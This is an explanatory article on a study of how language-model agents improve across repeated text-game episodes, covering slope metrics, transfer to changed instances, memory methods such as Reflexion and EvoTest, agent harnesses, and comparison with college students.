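Here t is the episode number, yₜ is the score in that episode, and t̄ and ȳ are their averages. Suppose an agent scores 20, 40, 30, 60 and 50 in five episodes. The average score is 40 and the average episode number is 3. The top of the fraction is (−2)(−20) + (−1)(0) + (0)(−10) + (1)(20) + (2)(10) = 80, and the bottom is 4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4 = 10, so the slope is 8 points per episode.

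The table shows the slopes of nine agents over ten episodes. An *agent program*, or harness, is the software that connects a model to the game and manages its records. OpenCode is an open-source program that works with many models, while Claude Code and Codex were each made by the developer of the models they ran here.

| Model | Agent program | Same instance | Changing instances | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
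| Claude Sonnet 5 | OpenCode | 4.90 | 2.23 | 2.67 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | OpenCode | 4.49 | 2.34 | 2.15 |
| GPT-5.6-SOL | OpenCode | 3.72 | 1.78 | 1.94 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | OpenCode | 4.50 | 2.76 | 1.73 |
| Kimi K3 | OpenCode | 4.19 | 3.31 | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 5 | OpenCode | 4.10 | 3.51 | 0.59 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 4.30 | 3.77 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.6-SOL | Codex | 2.51 | 2.71 | −0.19 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | OpenCode | 3.16 | 3.57 | −0.41 |

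All nine agents improved even when the instances changed, so they carried over something useful. Their average slope was 2.9, compared with 4.0 when the instance repeated. Over ten episodes, Sonnet 5's line rises by 44 points when the instance repeats and by 20 when it changes. Opus 5's line in OpenCode rises by 37 and 32 points, respectively.

### How far the slopes can be trusted

Three trials per game leave a lot of room for chance. For these nine agents, Li and colleagues report standard deviations of 1.1 to 2.1 for the slope of a single run through the re-shuffled games. If the control runs vary as much, the difference between two three-run averages has a standard error of about 0.9 to 1.7. These figures probably overstate the noise, because they come from a scoring scheme that uses only five episodes for most games, and slopes over ten episodes are steadier. Sonnet 5's drop of 2.67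 is large even compared with these figures. The drops of less than one point and the two small gains could easily be due to chance.

The average also gives 43% of its weight to two of the ten re-shuffled games, Roadside Observatory and Mola Tea, because Li and colleagues count their hardest games three times. Qwen's figures cover only nine of the ten games.

A bigger problem is that a slope measures improvement, which depends on where the agent starts. In Plague, Claude Opus 5.5 reached 100 points in the first episode of every trial, so its slope could only be zero or negative. (Opus 5.5 was in the general comparison of models but not in the transfer test.) The slope also understates very fast learning. An agent that scores 0 in its first episode and 100 in the next nine has a slope of 5.5, while one that climbs steadily from 0 to 100 over the ten episodes has a slope of 11.1.

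This matters most in the control, where an agent that finds a good sequence of actions can repeat it. If it finds the sequence early, its control slope will be low, and changing the instances will appear to reduce that slope very little. This may have happened with GPT-5.6-SOL, whose slope fell by 1.94 in OpenCode and not at all in Codex. More than half of that difference comes from Codex's lower slope in the control. With changing instances, Codex improved about as fast as Gemini 3.5 Flash (2.71 against 2.76), although Gemini's slope had fallen by 1.73. Codex did better than OpenCode with changing instances, so the agent program may well affect transfer, but the difference between the two drops exaggerates the effect.

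The instances may also differ in difficulty. The scores of all three models that Li and colleagues tested without memory tended to fall during the first five episodes of Butterfly, a game about breeding insects, and to rise during those of Haunted Inn. An agent without memory can't learn from one episode to the next, so the instances were probably getting harder in Butterfly and easier in Haunted Inn. Across all the re-shuffled games, these trends seem to have largely cancelled out, at least for Opus 5. Its slope without memory was −0.41 when the instances changed and −0.49 when the instance stayed the same.

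### Remembering a position or a reason

Records of individual games suggest why some agents transfer more than others. In Poisoner, the player serves a king one of eight dishes at each of three banquets. In the version that Li and colleagues scored, the king accepts only dishes that are spicy, meaty, fragrant, soft and not sweet. Sourness, saltiness and temperature don't matter. Every menu has at least one dish that meets all five conditions and at least one that meets only four.

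In one run, GPT-5 Mini served the first dish on the menu at every banquet in three of its five episodes, although the king had accepted some dishes in that position and rejected others. It recorded this as a policy in its notes. In the control, the menu never changes, so returning to a position that had worked would succeed every time. With new menus, this shortcut doesn't help, because position no longer predicts which dishes the king will accept.

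Kimi K3 compared the dishes the king had accepted. An accepted dish must meet every condition, so if the king accepts one sour dish and one that isn't sour, sourness can't matter. Kimi ruled out temperature in the same way and then tested saltiness. Comparing accepted dishes narrows the possibilities quickly. If each of eight yes-or-no traits can be required, forbidden or irrelevant, there are 3⁸ = 6,561 possible rules. One accepted dish leaves 2⁸ = 256, because each trait is either irrelevant or must be as it is in that dish. A second accepted dish that differs in two traits leaves 64. A rejection is less informative, because the dish could have failed any of the conditions.

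Opus 5 worked out all five conditions in one of its runs and applied them to new menus, repeatedly scoring 100. Similarly, in SynergyCorp it learned which objects on a boss's desk go with which preferred actions. By its tenth episode, it could often choose an effective action for an unfamiliar boss immediately, and it scored 137. Gemini 3.5 Flash used one action to test each new boss and scored 84. Sonnet 5 worked out each boss's preferences from scratch by trying actions and scored 67. All three started from the same situation and had 30 actions each.

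In the lever puzzles, language models benefited from experience in an earlier room mainly after they found a first solution in the new one. In SynergyCorp, Opus 5 didn't need a first success with each boss to benefit from earlier experience, because the desk still held recognisable cues. This makes the game closer to a nuisance change than to a relabelling.

A model can know the rules and still fail. In a run of Haunted Inn, Opus 5 correctly stated that actors and scholars must not have adjacent rooms and that guests with lanterns must avoid the room with a mirror. It then gave each guest whichever room was safe at the time, so the last actor had no safe room. In the next episode, it kept suitable rooms in reserve. A score alone would not distinguish this planning error from a failure to remember the rules.

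Li and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations, so the cases don't show how common each behaviour is. GPT-5 Mini, which repeated a menu position, was not among the nine agents in the transfer test.

### Raw histories, lessons and workflows

What an agent remembers depends partly on how its software stores experience. Li and colleagues compared six methods using Kimi K3, Opus 5 and GPT-5 Mini. The third column of the table averages all three models over all 20 games, half of which never change, so it is not a direct test of transfer. The last two columns measure transfer directly, but only for Opus 5.

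| Method | What it carries into the next episode | Slope, all games | Opus 5, same instance | Opus 5, changing instances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Complete records of actions and feedback | 3.04 | 3.76 | 2.88 |
| Reflexion | Written lessons from each episode | 2.42 | 3.33 | 2.70 |
| ReasoningBank | A collection of reusable lessons | 1.82 | 2.48 | 2.09 |
| EvoTest | A revised prompt and a program that extracts key facts | 1.71 | 1.92 | 1.07 |
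| Agent Workflow Memory | Sequences of steps from successful episodes | 0.02 | −0.11 | 0.26 |
| Naive | Nothing | −0.10 | −0.49 | −0.41 |

Complete records gave the steepest slopes in all three columns, though their lead over Reflexion with changing instances is too small to mean much. Opus 5's slope fell by 0.88 with complete records and by 0.63 with Reflexion, so complete records did not make it less sensitive to change. Agent Workflow Memory shows no drop because it produced almost no learning. It does not use failed episodes, which may be a serious handicap when an agent has to find out what doesn't work.

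Li and colleagues argue that summaries can turn a guess into a fixed rule, whereas a complete record lets the agent reconsider the evidence. In their example, GemForge, players combine ingredients into gems and then combine those into more valuable ones. Opus 5 with EvoTest tried only one combination of gems, jade with opal, and got slag. Its prompt for the fifth episode then included a rule against ever combining gems of the second or third tier, including pairs it had not tried. Most pairs produce slag, so one failure was weak evidence that every pair would. The rule prevented the experiments that could have disproved it, and the agent's score stayed at 83 out of a possible 791.

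Results from GemForge also suggest that raw records are not always the better choice. Kimi K3 reached an average peak of 82% with EvoTest, compared with 29% when it had complete records. Opus 5 in OpenCode still had access to its earlier episodes, but it decided to "never combine tier-3 gems" and kept repeating a plan worth 426 points. So a model can adopt a rule prematurely even without a separate summarising step. GemForge never changes between episodes, so these cases show how such a rule blocks further learning, but not how it affects transfer.

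The agent program affected scores more than most memory methods did. Across all 20 games, Opus 5's average peak score was 60.9 with complete records alone, 74.5 in OpenCode and 81.8 in Claude Code. GPT-5.6-SOL reached 57.0 in OpenCode and 74.3 in Codex. OpenCode lets the model decide when to reread earlier feedback, write a program or check a plan, while the memory methods follow a fixed routine. Li and colleagues suggest that Claude Code and Codex do better than OpenCode because developers train their models to work with these programs.

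### The best human players and the average one

Li and colleagues also recruited college students, with 21 to 30 playing each game. They paid the students, with a bonus for the highest scores, and did not let them use AI tools or write code.

| Players | Average peak score | Average score | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best student in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | 7.33 |
| Opus 5 in Claude Code | 81.8 | 62.3 | 6.59 |
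| Best three students in each game | 79.1 | 50.1 | 5.54 |
| Best five students in each game | 75.1 | 47.1 | 4.62 |
| All eligible students | 43.6 | 31.2 | 2.72 |

The finding that top human players beat every agent depends on how the researchers formed the groups. For each game, they picked the students with the highest peak scores, so the "best student" can be a different person in every game. Each agent's score is an average of three trials, with no such selection. The best of many players will score above the average even if they differ only by luck. With 25 players whose scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 points, the best will be about 39 points above the average. The average student had a lower peak score than every agent except GPT-5 Mini in OpenCode.

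Li and colleagues suggest that people explore more. In the games that never change, the three best students repeated less of their previous action sequence than Opus 5 did with the six memory methods. After a drop in score, the students set a new personal best in the next episode in 13 of 39 cases, and the agents did so in 52 of 238. That difference could be due to chance, and the agents' total includes runs in which the agent had no memory of what had gone wrong.

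The students did best relative to the agents in games that reward new strategies, such as GemForge. Agents did better in Model Auditor, where they could write programs to test their theories about a machine. The two best students there made 40 and 17 tests in their first episodes but almost none in their last two. They may have become tired, frustrated or overconfident. The students played the re-shuffled games but not the control versions with a repeated instance, so their results can't show whether changing the instances slows people less than it slows the agents.
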